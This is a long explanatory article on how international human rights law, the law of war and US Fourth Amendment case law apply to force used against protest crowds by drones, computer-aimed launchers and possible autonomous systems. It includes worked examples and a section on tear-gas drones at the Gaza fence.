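# Legal standards for force by autonomous systems against civilian crowds

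## How the law judges police force, and what an autonomous crowd-control system is

Crowd control is the policing of protests, riots and other large gatherings. Officers do much of it by presence and persuasion, and when that fails they turn to less-lethal weapons such as batons, water cannon, tear gas or rubber bullets. These weapons are meant to incapacitate or disperse people with a lower risk of death than a firearm. Some police forces and armies now mount them on drones, robots and fixed posts, and software can do part of the aiming. The law on police force developed around an officer who stands in front of the crowd, sees what people are doing and holds the weapon. Whether it can also govern machines depends on what it requires of that officer and how much of the officer's role the machine has taken over.

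Suppose four hundred people are protesting in a city square. Most are chanting or standing about, but six at one corner are throwing stones at a line of police. A launcher loaded with tear gas is mounted on a mast above the square, with a camera and software that can detect a throwing arm. May the launcher fire, and if so, at whom and on whose decision?

### What the law demands of police force

Most modern rules on police force trace back to the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a United Nations congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990. The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but Casey-Maslen notes in *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* (2016) that the European and Inter-American courts of human rights cite them as authoritative, and he regards their core as binding on every state.

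Heyns (2014), then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, compared the national laws of 146 countries in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* and found wide departures from the international standard. Some laws left out necessity or proportionality. One let police use even lethal weapons to stop a demonstrator from passing a barrier. In the United States, the Supreme Court's test from *Graham v. Connor* (1989) is whether a reasonable officer at the scene could have used the same force.

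A later handbook, UN Human Rights' *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019), lists five principles (legality, precaution, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination) and covers accountability in a separate chapter. All six apply to the launcher in the square.

Legality means that a published law must authorise the force. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations*, that law must specify who may use force, when and how. If a statute empowers "a police officer" to use force and the launcher's software releases the gas, it is unclear which officer, if any, has used the power.

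Necessity has three parts in Heyns's account. Force must be unavoidable if police are to achieve a lawful aim, it must be no greater than the aim requires, and it must answer an immediate threat, which Heyns describes as "a matter of seconds, not hours". The Basic Principles accordingly put non-violent means first. The time limit is the hard part for a machine to meet. Suppose one of the six drops his last stone and walks off towards the tram. An officer who fires at him now acts unlawfully because the need has passed. A launcher that had marked him as a thrower and kept tracking him would make the same error unless its designers had made the mark expire.

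Heyns pictures necessity as a ladder of rising force and proportionality as the limit on how far up police may go, even if only a higher rung would work. The standard example is an unarmed thief who is getting away. If shooting him is the only way to stop him, it is necessary in the narrow sense but still unlawful, because an arrest for theft is not worth a life. Proportionality compares the harm that force does with the harm it prevents. Casey-Maslen notes that people often mistake it for the duty to use minimum force, or for a rule that police may only match the suspect's level of violence. In the square, gas may be the only thing that would stop the stone-throwing, but it may still be too much if the stones are falling short of the police line and there are small children near the fountain. Sensors can't make that comparison, so someone has to make it, either on the spot or beforehand.

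Precaution is the duty to plan, equip and train so that force is avoidable or its harm stays low. The leading case is *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), in which soldiers shot dead a group of terrorists who they wrongly but honestly believed were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights found that the state had violated the right to life through its poor control and organisation of the operation as a whole, not through the shooting itself. For a launcher that fires by software, nearly every important choice is made at the planning stage, including where to mount it, what movement counts as a throw, what tests it must pass and who may switch it on. The Basic Principles call for careful evaluation of "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" to minimise the danger to uninvolved people. This provision fits quite well here, although its drafters were thinking of simpler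 devices.

The rule against discrimination covers effects as well as intentions. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* tells police forces to watch for discriminatory effects of their tactics, including their use of new technologies. Police would breach this rule by using a camera that misread one group's gestures more often than another's, even if no officer intended to discriminate.

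The Basic Principles also cover accountability after force is used. Governments must treat arbitrary or abusive force as a crime, require reports when force injures or kills, and give victims access to an independent process. Superiors are responsible for unlawful force that they knew or should have known about and did not try to stop. States may not punish an officer who refuses an order to use force because it conflicts with the principles, and an officer who obeys a manifestly unlawful order despite having a real chance to refuse cannot use the order as a defence. These two rules depend on a person at the end of the chain of command who might refuse. An autonomous launcher removes that person, and the safeguard is lost however accurately the launcher aims.

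### The same words in war

Armies also use the words "necessity", "proportionality" and "precaution", but with different meanings, and the confusion matters because soldiers police crowds in many places. The wartime rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*). That test leaves out harm to enemy fighters, whereas the policing test, according to the ICRC factsheet, includes the expected injury to the person who poses the threat as well as to bystanders.

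*The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli 2013), the record of an ICRC meeting of 22 experts, describes other differences between the law of war and the law on police force. The law of war allows soldiers to kill a legitimate target, while police must capture a suspect if they can and may kill only as a last resort to protect life. The law of war also tolerates more accidental deaths, does not require soldiers to try less-lethal weapons first, and has no equivalent of the duty to investigate every alleged violation of the right to life.

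The law of war applies only in armed conflict, while human rights law, the main source of the policing rules, applies in both peace and war. The policing rules therefore govern a riot in a country at peace, however violent it becomes. Under the Basic Principles, a public emergency does not justify departing from the principles. Their definition of "law enforcement officials" includes soldiers who exercise police powers, so the same rules apply to those soldiers.

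The difficult case is a riot during an armed conflict, especially when fighters mix with the demonstrators. Gaggioli's record shows that specialists disagreed about which rules apply. Some thought that the law of war displaces the policing rules in a conflict. Others looked at where the event takes place, how far the state controls the area or how intense the violence there is. The UN Human Rights Committee was later firmer about peaceful assemblies. It said that policing rules continue to govern force against them during a conflict, and that nobody may target civilians in the crowd with lethal force except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. In most circumstances, throwing stones at soldiers falls well short of direct participation, though a government that calls the crowd a cover for an armed group will say otherwise.

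### One crowd, many people

Article 21 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right of peaceful assembly. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, describes this as an individual right that people exercise together. Each person in a crowd therefore holds the right separately and can lose it only through their own conduct.

The Committee sets a fairly high threshold for losing the protection of Article 21. Violence means physical force against others that is likely to injure or kill, or serious damage to property; pushing, shoving and blocked traffic do not qualify. Wearing a gas mask or a helmet does not by itself prove violent intent. Assemblies are presumed peaceful, and isolated violence by some participants does not count against the rest. Taking part loses protection only when violence is "manifestly widespread". Six stone-throwers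 in a crowd of four hundred fall far short of this. The other 394 keep their right to be there. The six lose the protection of Article 21 but keep their other rights, so necessity and proportionality still limit what police may do to them.

This is why the choice of weapon matters so much. Some less-lethal weapons, such as rubber bullets and electroshock devices, strike one person at a time. Police using them can in principle make an individual assessment, which means judging what a particular person is doing before using force on them. Area weapons such as tear gas affect everyone in a space, including both the man with the stone and the woman selling drinks behind him, so police can judge at most the crowd as a whole and the place it is in.

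The Committee prefers force against a specific person or group engaged in violence. It accepts tear gas and water cannon only as a last resort, after a spoken warning and with enough time for people to leave. Police should not use tear gas in confined spaces, where it can kill, and they must guard against a stampede. The rule for firearms is much stricter. Police may fire only at targeted individuals, and only when strictly necessary against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The Committee applies the same threshold to rubber-coated metal bullets.

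A weapon that can single out one person does not always do so in practice. The law chapter of *Lethal in Disguise 2*, a study by the civil liberties network INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, reports that police partially blinded eight people across the United States on 30 May 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd. In Denver, a pepper ball, a small projectile filled with irritant, blinded a bystander in one eye as he walked home near a protest. Human officers caused these injuries with hand-held weapons. The fair comparison for a machine is the actual record of police at protests, which falls well short of the Basic Principles.

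### How much the machine decides

Although people tend to call any armed robot or drone "autonomous" in public debate, there are three degrees of autonomy worth distinguishing, because the law applies at a different point in each.

A **remotely operated system** applies force only when a distant human operator triggers it, such as a drone that drops tear gas when its pilot presses a button. The policing rules apply with little difficulty, since the pilot uses force much as an officer on the ground does. But a pilot watching through a camera a hundred metres up may not see enough to judge whether force is necessary, so this needs checking.

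In a **computer-aimed system**, software finds, tracks or aims at a target, and a human decides whether to fire. A crowd-control example is a launcher on a post that locks on to a person and follows them as they move, while a soldier at a screen gives or withholds the order. The human decides after the software has picked out a possible target.

An **autonomous system**, once switched on, selects a person or an area and applies force without a further human decision. The launcher in the square would be one if its operators set it to fire at any arm making a throwing motion and left it running. Almost all the crowd-control machines that police and armies have deployed still have a human operator, so full autonomy is mostly a question about future purchases. Heyns drew the same distinction for lethal weapons in 2014. People on the ground choose an armed drone's target and when it fires, while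 an autonomous weapon would select both after activation. In 2020 the Human Rights Committee ruled out the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons for law enforcement at assemblies.

The boundary between the second degree and the third is less clear than the definitions suggest. If the software proposes forty targets a minute and the soldier approves each with a tap, the soldier formally makes every decision but in practice decides very little. The soldier lacks what lawyers and diplomats call "meaningful human control", which is involvement informed and timely enough that the person truly decides on the use of force. How much time and information that takes is disputed, and the answer is probably different for a puff of gas than for a bullet.

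One argument for autonomous systems is that they do not panic or lose their temper. They also have no body to protect, so self-defence, which justifies a large part of lawful police force, mostly does not apply, and a launcher can wait where a frightened officer cannot. The objection is that necessity and proportionality require a judgment about a particular person at a particular moment, while an autonomous system can only apply a judgment that somebody made earlier about a type of movement or place. Better sensors would reduce the number of mistakes, but the system would still be applying a general rule, such as one about throwing motions, instead of making a decision about the individual. The main disagreement is over whether the law should accept the earlier judgment as a substitute, perhaps for gas but never for bullets.

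### Five questions for any case

To compare a drone over a protest with a gun on a border fence, one has to put the same questions to both.

1. **Who or what decided at the moment of force?** The answer turns on what the operator saw and how long they had. The manufacturer's description of the product is weak evidence.
2. **What legal test applied?** It may be a national rule such as the American one, the human rights standard or the law of war, and the same shot can be lawful under one and unlawful under another.
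3. **Did anyone assess the individual?** For an area weapon the answer is nearly always no, and then it matters whether the crowd as a whole had become violent.
4. **Was there a warning?** The Basic Principles require a clear one before police use firearms, with narrow exceptions and with time for people to heed it. A recorded message that nobody can hear over the chanting does not meet that standard.
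5. **Who answered for the result?** It might be the operator, a commander, the police force, the manufacturer or the state. It might also be nobody, and some philosophers and lawyers expect autonomous weapons to make that outcome common, a worry that goes by the name of the responsibility gap.

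## The American reasonableness test in protest cases

American constitutional law has no separate rules of necessity, proportionality and precaution for the police. People injured by police usually sue under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the court decides whether the force was reasonable. The Supreme Court developed this test in cases about a few officers and one suspect, and it fits crowds badly. In the protest cases below, human officers chose where and when to fire, so the rulings apply to autonomous systems only by analogy. They are still the best guide to how an American court would treat such a system, because they show where the law relies on a person holding the weapon.

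### What judges weigh

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, went into a North Carolina shop for orange juice to head off an insulin reaction, saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car in which Graham was a passenger. By the time police learned that nothing had happened in the shop, Graham had a broken foot and an injured shoulder. Connor's side argued that courts should look for "malicious and sadistic" force. Justice Rehnquist rejected this argument, according to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Motive matters under the Eighth Amendment, which covers the punishment of convicted prisoners, but not under the Fourth. Whether force violates the Fourth Amendment depends on whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether the officer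 was malicious or well-meaning.

A judge applying *Graham* first considers how severe the force was, going by the weapon and the injury. The judge then considers how much the police needed it, using three factors: how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the person was resisting arrest or running away. Finally the judge weighs the force against the need. In the Ninth Circuit's *Puente v. City of Phoenix* (2024), a case about tear gas outside a political rally, the judges described the threat as generally the most important factor. They also counted warnings and the availability of milder methods. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for nine western states, and many of the leading protest cases come from there.)

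Still, the same judges repeated that police "are not required to use the least intrusive degree of force possible". This is the main difference between the American test and the human rights rule of necessity. If a shouted order and a pepper ball would both have cleared a doorway, necessity requires the order, while under *Graham* the pepper ball may still be reasonable, although the failure to try a shouted order first counts against the officer.

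Under *Graham*, judges must also take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. They must allow for the fact that officers often make "split-second judgments" in conditions that are "tense, uncertain, and rapidly evolving".

Deadly force is governed by a firmer rule, older than *Graham*. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot Edward Garner, a fifteen-year-old, as he climbed a fence to flee a burgled house, although the officer was reasonably sure he was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force against a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury, and that they should warn him first if they can. Garner closely resembled the unarmed thief used as an example in human rights textbooks, and the ruling is about as near as American case law comes to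 a rule of proportionality.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the newest addition to the test, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a rule that limited courts to the moment of threat when judging an officer's use of force. Roberto Felix, a Texas deputy, had stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, according to Lexipol's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects 5th Circuit's 'Moment-of-Threat' Rule*, fired two shots through the top of the car, killing Barnes. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, considered only the two seconds Felix spent on the doorsill and ignored his decision to jump there. The journal commentary *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* records that even judges who applied this rule disliked it. Justice Kagan, quoted by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal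 advocacy group, wrote that a court cannot review all the circumstances "if it has put on chronological blinders".

*Barnes* matters for machines because people make most of the choices about a machine before any threat appears. A court that could look only at the last two seconds, when a launcher responded to a thrown object, could not consider who had set the launcher's firing threshold or skipped its tests. But the justices left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger can make the force that follows less reasonable.

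### When force against a crowd is a seizure

The reasonableness test applies only if the police have seized someone. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), William Brower was fleeing police in a stolen car when he hit an eighteen-wheel lorry and died. According to his family, the police had parked the lorry across an unlit highway behind a bend. The Supreme Court held that police seize a person when they stop him by means intentionally applied, and that a roadblock meets this definition. By contrast, if a parked police car slips its brake and pins a passer-by against a wall, he may have an ordinary injury claim, but he has not been seized, even if he turns out to be a wanted murderer.

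In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021) the Court added that force can be a seizure even if the person does not stop. Officers shot Roxanne Torres as she drove away, and she kept driving. They had still seized her, because they had applied force to her body with intent to restrain her. Judges infer that intent from the officers' outward conduct, not their thoughts. This is usually easy with a single suspect but harder with a crowd, because police who fire on a crowd often want people to leave rather than stay.

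The Ninth Circuit case *Timothy Nelson v. City of Davis* (2012) arose when police were clearing a large student party from an apartment complex in Davis, California. Nelson and his friends stood in a breezeway, trying to leave and waiting for instructions. Without giving an audible warning, officers shot pepperballs towards the group, and one hit Nelson in the eye. He collapsed and lay in pain for ten to fifteen minutes. His sight was permanently damaged, and according to Courthouse News he lost his athletic scholarship. The same report says one officer testified to being told to shoot into the crowd, and another admitted to targeting people in Nelson's group.

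The officers argued that they had not seized Nelson, since nobody had meant to hit him. The judges disagreed because the officers had deliberately fired at his group and had stopped him from moving. They also found the force unreasonable. Willamette Law Online's *Nelson v. City of Davis* (2012) quotes the opinion's description of the students, who "pose no threat and have committed, at most, minor offenses".

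Twelve years later, *Puente* reached the opposite result on gas. About 6,000 people had gathered outside a rally by President Trump in Phoenix in August 2017. Most were peaceful, but some threw bottles and rocks, and a group tried to push down a fence. Then someone threw a canister of unknown gas at the police, and a burning device followed. Within about three minutes, a lieutenant decided to clear the area with tear gas and flash-bang grenades. At 8:52 p.m., about 15 minutes after the gas began, the police announced from a helicopter that the assembly was unlawful, but many people could not hear the announcement properly over the noise.

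Protesters whom the gas had driven out sued as a group. The judges assumed, without deciding, that gas can be physical force against a person's body, but they found no intent to restrain anyone. They compared the police to a librarian, who does not seize readers by telling them to leave at closing time but does seize a reader by grabbing him and marching him to the door. They reasoned that gas that drives people away is more like the closing-time announcement. The comparison is odd because tear gas, unlike an announcement, makes people choke until they obey, but the definition of seizure depends on confinement, not pain.

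Without a seizure, a much weaker test replaces *Graham*. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive people of liberty without due process, force is unlawful only if it "shocks the conscience". Officers who had time to deliberate breach this standard if they were deliberately indifferent to the harm, but officers forced into a snap judgment breach it only if they acted with a purpose to harm unrelated to legitimate policing. The Phoenix judges applied the purpose-to-harm test, and the protesters lost. The late announcement did not affect the result, though it would have counted heavily under the UN Human Rights Committee's rule on warnings.

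People hit by projectiles were in a slightly stronger position. Ira Yedlin went back to shaking the fence eleven seconds after a first volley, and pepper balls hit him in the face, back and legs. The court accepted that this might have been a Fourth Amendment seizure but found the force reasonable, because breaching the fence would have endangered officers, bystanders and perhaps the President's motorcade.

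Later cases draw the same distinction between objects that strike people and substances that drift over them. In *Sanderlin v. Dwyer* (2024), decided shortly before *Puente*, the Ninth Circuit treated a shot from a less-lethal launcher at a San Jose protester as a seizure and left its reasonableness to a jury. In *Cheairs v. City of Seattle* (2025), the same court ruled for the city on every claim after an officer threw a blast ball, a device that bursts loudly to startle people, towards a crowd and injured a man who was filming. In January 2026, in a case brought by David Saccoccio, the Ninth Circuit (2026) held that an irritant round that broke his arm was force capable of serious injury, so only a strong public interest could justify it. The officer's side, in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), asked the Supreme Court that May to review the ruling, pointing out that Saccoccio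 was climbing a fence and ignoring orders to stop.

The weapon a police force buys therefore largely determines which test a court will apply. A drone that fires pepper balls at marked individuals comes under *Graham*, while one that releases gas to clear a square comes under the more lenient conscience test, at least in the western states. The human rights standard is stricter on gas, which it treats as the last resort.

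### Retaliation and the injunctions of 2025 and 2026

Protesters can also sue under the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly. A plaintiff claiming retaliation must show that they were doing something the Constitution protects, that the official's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial or motivating factor in that response. The last element depends on the official's motive, which *Graham* excludes from the Fourth Amendment test. Since *Puente* leaves protesters with little protection against gas under the Fourth Amendment, retaliation claims have become important, and they were the main claims in the lawsuits over federal immigration agents' conduct at protests in 2025 and 2026.

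In June 2025, journalists, protesters and legal observers in Los Angeles sued the Department of Homeland Security. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California received sworn statements from nearly fifty people about rubber bullets, pepper balls and tear gas. In September it issued a preliminary injunction, which binds the government while the lawsuit is pending. The government appealed, and on 1 April 2026, in *LA Press Club v. Noem*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the agents had probably retaliated. Because direct proof of motive is rare, the judges relied on circumstantial evidence. Agents had repeatedly targeted journalists and observers who stood far from any trouble, and had fired on crowds that were already trying to leave. The department's written policies did not help its case because its agents had not followed them.

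The judges nevertheless struck down the injunction as too broad. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts may grant relief only to the people who sued, and parts of this order protected everyone. They also objected to its requirement of two audible warnings, reasoning that audibility is subjective and would invite endless disputes.

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Revised Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated 10 July, protects the named plaintiffs and the members of two press organisations in seven counties until the case ends. Agents may not use crowd-control weapons against these people unless they threaten immediate harm, physically impede federal operations, vandalise property or actively resist arrest. Agents may not fire projectiles at the head, neck, groin, back or other sensitive areas unless the person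 poses an immediate threat of death or serious injury. Agents must give a warning first when feasible, but the judge dropped any rule about its volume because agents in the field may have no loudspeaker. He also declined to make members wear a badge or lanyard, so neither an agent nor a camera can tell by sight which photographers the order covers.

The Portland case, which involved more disorder by protesters, had the opposite result. Protesters held at least 150 demonstrations outside the city's immigration building between June 2025 and February 2026. Some of them threw bricks, blocked the driveway and tried to break in. A trial judge barred agents from using chemical or projectile weapons unless the specific target posed an imminent threat of physical harm. The Ninth Circuit's *Dickinson v. Trump* (2026) order suspended that injunction in April 2026, and the same three judges vacated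 it on 10 November in their *Dickinson v. Trump* (2026) opinion on the full appeal.

The appeals court panel that overturned the pause on chemical munitions near Portland's ICE facility held that officers may use non-lethal weapons against "imminent lawlessness", which includes trespass, vandalism and blocked traffic. The judges found that the five plaintiffs, who described themselves as peaceful, were more plausibly "unfortunate collateral casualties" than targets. They held that even excessive force would not by itself prove hostility to speech. Because the plaintiffs had sued the government and not individual agents, they also had to prove a policy, pattern or practice of retaliation. Judge de Alba dissented from part of the April order but agreed that the injunction went too far. OPB's *Appeals court panel overturns pause on chemical munitions use near Portland ICE facility* (2026) notes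 that chemical weapons had not been an issue at the building for months, and that the ruling and a second one issued the same day do not necessarily end either lawsuit.

The Chicago case produced no appellate ruling on the merits. A trial judge, Sara Ellis, restricted federal agents' crowd-control methods in November 2025, and within two weeks the Seventh Circuit's order in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025) put her injunction on hold. The plaintiffs dropped the suit in December, which spared them an unfavourable precedent, according to a New York Times comment reported by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. On 5 March 2026 a divided panel vacated the injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026) reports that the majority called the injunction "overbroad" and "constitutionally suspect" and said that, unless it was vacated, the plaintiffs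 could refile and seek the same order again.

Of the three orders, only the narrowed Los Angeles one remained by early December 2026. Machines played a minor role in these disputes, and agents made the decisions to fire. Hugo Rios, one of the Portland plaintiffs, recalled automated loudspeaker warnings about trespassing and gas before agents hit him with pepper balls.

### The Davis breezeway with a machine

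Suppose the police in Davis had used an autonomous launcher in place of the officers who fired. They mount it opposite the apartment building, load it with pepperballs and draw a boundary around the complex on a screen. They set it to fire at anyone still inside the boundary two minutes after a recorded order to leave. Nelson and his friends stand in the breezeway as before. They can't hear the recording, and other officers are blocking the way out. The launcher fires at the group and hits Nelson in the eye.

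A court would first ask whether Nelson was seized. Nobody chose him as a target at the moment of firing, but *Brower* suggests that this does not defeat his claim. The police in that case put a lorry across the highway to stop whoever came round the bend. Here they set up a launcher to hit people who stayed put, with a projectile that can stop a person moving, which looks like force intentionally applied. The police could reply, as in *Puente*, that they only wanted to empty the building, but the Davis officers also wanted that and lost.

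The force is equally severe whether a person or an autonomous system fires. In *Puente*, the judges repeated that the risk of injury from a pepperball's impact is "significant", and Nelson's injury was severe.

On the first *Graham* factor, Nelson could be suspected of, at most, a minor offence such as remaining after an order to disperse. The launcher's rule treats that offence alone as sufficient. It does not distinguish a trespasser from a guest trying to leave, and no later step corrects this.

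The threat factor is worse for the police. Nelson threatened nobody, and the launcher had no setting that took threats into account, whereas an officer might have claimed to see something alarming in the breezeway. The police could add a threat detector, but someone would have to decide what counts as a threat and show that the software recognises it in the dark, at a party where people wave their arms for harmless reasons.

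The third factor, resistance, shows the difference most clearly. The software would treat a person who stays for two minutes after the recording as refusing to leave. Nelson stayed because officers stood in the exit. Any of them could have found that out by walking over, and a reasonable officer on the scene would have known it. Unless a court attributes that officer's knowledge to the machine's operators, the police would benefit from using equipment that detects less than an officer would. Warnings and milder alternatives count against the police for the same reason, since the recording was inaudible and somebody could have told the students where to go.

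Every factor therefore weighs against the launcher, as it did against the officers. The case would be harder if a student beside Nelson threw a bottle and the software, now set to respond to throwing, aimed at that student but hit Nelson. Several American appeals courts have held that police do not seize a bystander whom they hit with a shot meant for someone else. The Davis officers could not use that argument because they had fired towards the whole group. The owners of a launcher that aims at one person could use it, and Nelson's claim would be weaker even though his injury was the same.

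### Haste, intent and motive

The worked example shows three places where American law assumes that a human is using the force, and this assumption causes a different problem in each.

The allowance for split-second judgment fits autonomous systems worse than the rest of the test does. Courts make it because a frightened person has to act before thinking the situation through. Software reacts in milliseconds, but it applies judgments that people made over months of writing and testing, with time to revise them. An operator who has one second to approve a target proposed by a computer-aimed system does have to decide quickly, but a designer set that time limit. *Barnes v. Felix* allows a court to consider such earlier choices, though the justices left open whether and how an officer's own role in creating a danger affects the analysis.

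Programming a gas launcher in advance could also strengthen protesters' claims. In *Puente* the protesters had to prove a purpose to harm because the lieutenant had about three minutes to decide, with objects flying. Officers who programme a launcher the week before an event have what the Supreme Court has called "time to make unhurried judgments". The test for their choices should therefore be deliberate indifference, which a plaintiff can meet by showing that they knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Police lawyers would answer that the court should examine the decision to switch the launcher on, made when the crowd was already out of control. No case settles which decision a court should examine.

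Intent is easier to assess because, under *Torres*, judges look to outward conduct, which includes the weapon, its placement and its settings. A log of those settings is better evidence than an officer's memory. Errors are harder to classify. If a short circuit fires the launcher, the closest precedent is the police car that slips its brake, and the injured person has no Fourth Amendment claim. If the software mistakes a raised phone for a raised bottle, the launcher has done what its operators installed it to do, but to the wrong person. In *Brower* the Court accepted that police can seize someone by mistake, provided that they meant to seize somebody. Misclassification seems to fall under that rule, although a police force would have every reason to call it a malfunction. Police dogs that bite the wrong person raise a similar question.

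A launcher has no motive, so a retaliation claim must find one in the person who sent the machine to this protest rather than another, chose its settings or left it running. The kind of circumstantial evidence that succeeded in Los Angeles would also be somewhat weaker. Hostility is a natural explanation when an agent shoots a journalist standing far from any trouble, but a faulty sensor is at least as plausible when a machine does it.

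However, software could make the policy requirement in *Dickinson* easier to satisfy. The Portland judges would not infer a policy from scattered incidents among hundreds of encounters. A launcher's settings apply at every encounter, and if they include a rule that raises the threat score of people holding signs or cameras, that rule is itself a written policy. Much would depend on whether plaintiffs could obtain and understand the settings.

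The government wanted the Los Angeles order's ban on shots to sensitive areas to cover only wilful strikes, but the judge refused. With that limit, the ban would have had almost no effect on an autonomous launcher.

### The case for a stricter standard, and the case against

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, took up these problems early in *Policing Police Robots* (2016), published in the year that Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives. She expected some future police robots to be able to use force against people. She argued that they might make policing safer for both officers and suspects, but that lawmakers should decide soon how to design and regulate them and which uses to prohibit. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, was more sceptical in *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"*, also from 2016. His "deadly design problem" is how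 to build a robot that might use violent force on people, or whether to rule that out. He thought a robot might be able to recognise a gesture of surrender, but that much of the legal guidance on force is subtler.

Under *Graham*, American courts tolerate some force that turns out to have been unnecessary, because officers are mortal and afraid and have to act fast. The argument for a stricter standard is that these reasons don't apply to a machine, so its owners should have to show that force was needed and that waiting, warning or retreating would have failed. Scale also supports a stricter standard, because one officer who misreads gestures injures a few people in a career, while a software fault repeats wherever the police have installed it.

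The strongest objection to holding machines to a stricter test than officers is that police use much of their force to protect others. In Phoenix the fence stood between the crowd and a presidential motorcade, and a launcher that held fire because it was not itself in danger would have left other people exposed. A stricter test would also lead police forces to send officers instead, and the record of officers is poor. Tucker Collins swore in a declaration to the Los Angeles court that he lost an eye to a less-lethal round outside a federal detention centre in March 2026. A rule that kept a more accurate launcher out of use could lead to more eye injuries. The legal objection is that *Graham* already has judges look at all the circumstances, including the absence of danger to officers.

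That last objection is largely right, and it weakens the case for the machines as much as the case against them. Under the existing standard, a court can hold that a launcher's owners may not justify its use of force by claiming fear or haste on its behalf. The court can apply the threat factor to the people actually at risk and refuse the split-second allowance for decisions made in advance. An officer who had to act in a hurry would keep the allowance for that act. This approach would not require police to use the minimum force necessary. American police do not have that duty now, with or without machines, and a legislature would have to impose it.

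Police have found gas the easiest weapon to use from the air. Under *Puente*, a drone that drops gas to clear a square seizes nobody, so the *Graham* reasonableness test, however strictly read, would not apply to it in the western states.

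## Gas drones at the Gaza fence and computer-aimed launchers in Hebron

The earliest recorded use of tear gas drones against protesters was at the fence between Gaza and Israel in 2018. In 2022 the Israeli army mounted launchers with target-tracking software above two places in the occupied West Bank. Both weapons had a human operator. In May 2018 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on when soldiers at the Gaza fence could shoot protesters, and its reasoning about people who lead a crowd would matter to any software built to identify them.

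### The drones and how they released gas

The protests, which organisers called the Great March of Return, began on 30 March 2018 and continued weekly. Tens of thousands of people demanded the return of Palestinian refugees to land now in Israel and an end to the blockade of Gaza. Many came as families. Some protesters threw stones, burned tyres, cut wire or flew kites carrying burning material, and the army reported gunfire and explosives on some days.

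Soldiers had trouble using gas from the ground. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the independent international Commission of inquiry* (2019) records the army's explanation that the usual sea breeze from Gaza towards Israel carried the gas back to the soldiers, and that launchers on the earth banks behind the fence could not reach far enough. Drones solved the problem of range. CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* (2018) reports that on the first day of the protests a reporter saw a drone drop about ten canisters from a height of 10 to 20 metres, and that a Border Police spokesman confirmed the deployment.

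Experts described what seem to have been at least three models of gas drone for Middle East Eye's *Drones over Gaza* (2018). The Cyclone, made by the Israeli company ISPRA, carried a box of light aluminium cartridges that burned up after release. According to DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, ISPRA had shown it at a Paris arms fair in 2015. Another drone sprayed gas directly, like an aerosol. A helicopter-style drone carried rubber grenades with metal tops, which burst and gave off gas as they fell. By mid-May this model was by far the most common. An Israeli officer also told Janes about a multirotor drone named Sea of Tears, which drops standard tear gas canisters.

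The release mechanism on the helicopter-style drone was simple. James Bevan, who runs the weapons-tracing group Conflict Armament Research, thought that the ground crew pulled the pins by hand after securing the grenades in a spring-loaded rack. The controller flew the drone over the chosen spot and opened the rack, perhaps by sending a signal to a small motor that drew back a retaining pin. The grenades then fell out. According to INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, the system that Israeli forces buy has a camera and can drop its capsules singly or all at once. ISPRA makes the capsules and another Israeli company, SPECRYS, makes the release system. (A device bearing the SPECRYS name reportedly came from a drone that crashed at a protest in Tirana in November 2026, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve*.)

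These drones were therefore remotely operated systems. A person chose the place, the moment and the number of capsules, and the machine selected nothing.

### What the gas and the canisters did

The most serious drone incident on record happened on 13 April 2018 near Khan Younis, in southern Gaza. The UN Human Rights Council's commission found that a drone had dropped canisters on a field hospital clearly marked with medical insignia. A doctor said canisters went through the tent roof and the gas affected about 40 medical workers and 10 patients. Another witness saw several drones arrive one after another. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights report that, on another occasion, a foreign correspondent saw a drone drop gas on a communal tent full of women and children about 500 metres from the fence. Middle East Eye said a drone had gassed one of its reporters, who was with a group of journalists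 whose vehicles were marked "Press".

All of these people were well away from any stone-throwing, and in each case a human controller had a camera. It is unclear from the accounts whether the controllers misread the image, aimed badly or did not care. Any of these would breach the rule that police may use gas at an assembly only as a last resort.

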